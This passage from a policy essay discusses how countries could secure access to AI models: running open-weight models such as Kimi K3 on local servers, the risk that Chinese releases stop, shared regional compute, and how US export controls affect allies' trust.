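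Running an open-weight model locally is fairly cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in 4 bits. One server with eight B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model. A country would need thousands of these servers for its whole population, but it could keep essential government work going with far fewer.

The weakness of this plan is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones, for example if criminals used them against Chinese targets. The current versions would keep working but soon be out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining several partial measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, local inference, open-weight models as a reserve, and computing power shared by neighboring countries. They don't think most countries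 can train leading models of their own.

American officials could reasonably welcome some of this. A European datacenter with Nvidia chips earns money for an American company, and it can take over work from a site in the Gulf that Iran has bombed. The siting argument also depends on allies being willing to host American AI, and they will be less willing if they expect to lose access to the models in their own datacenters. Washington could reassure them with little effort by publishing its criteria for withdrawing a model and promising allies a period of notice. Allies might still doubt the promise, because BIS can impose the next restriction as it did the last, with a letter to one company.
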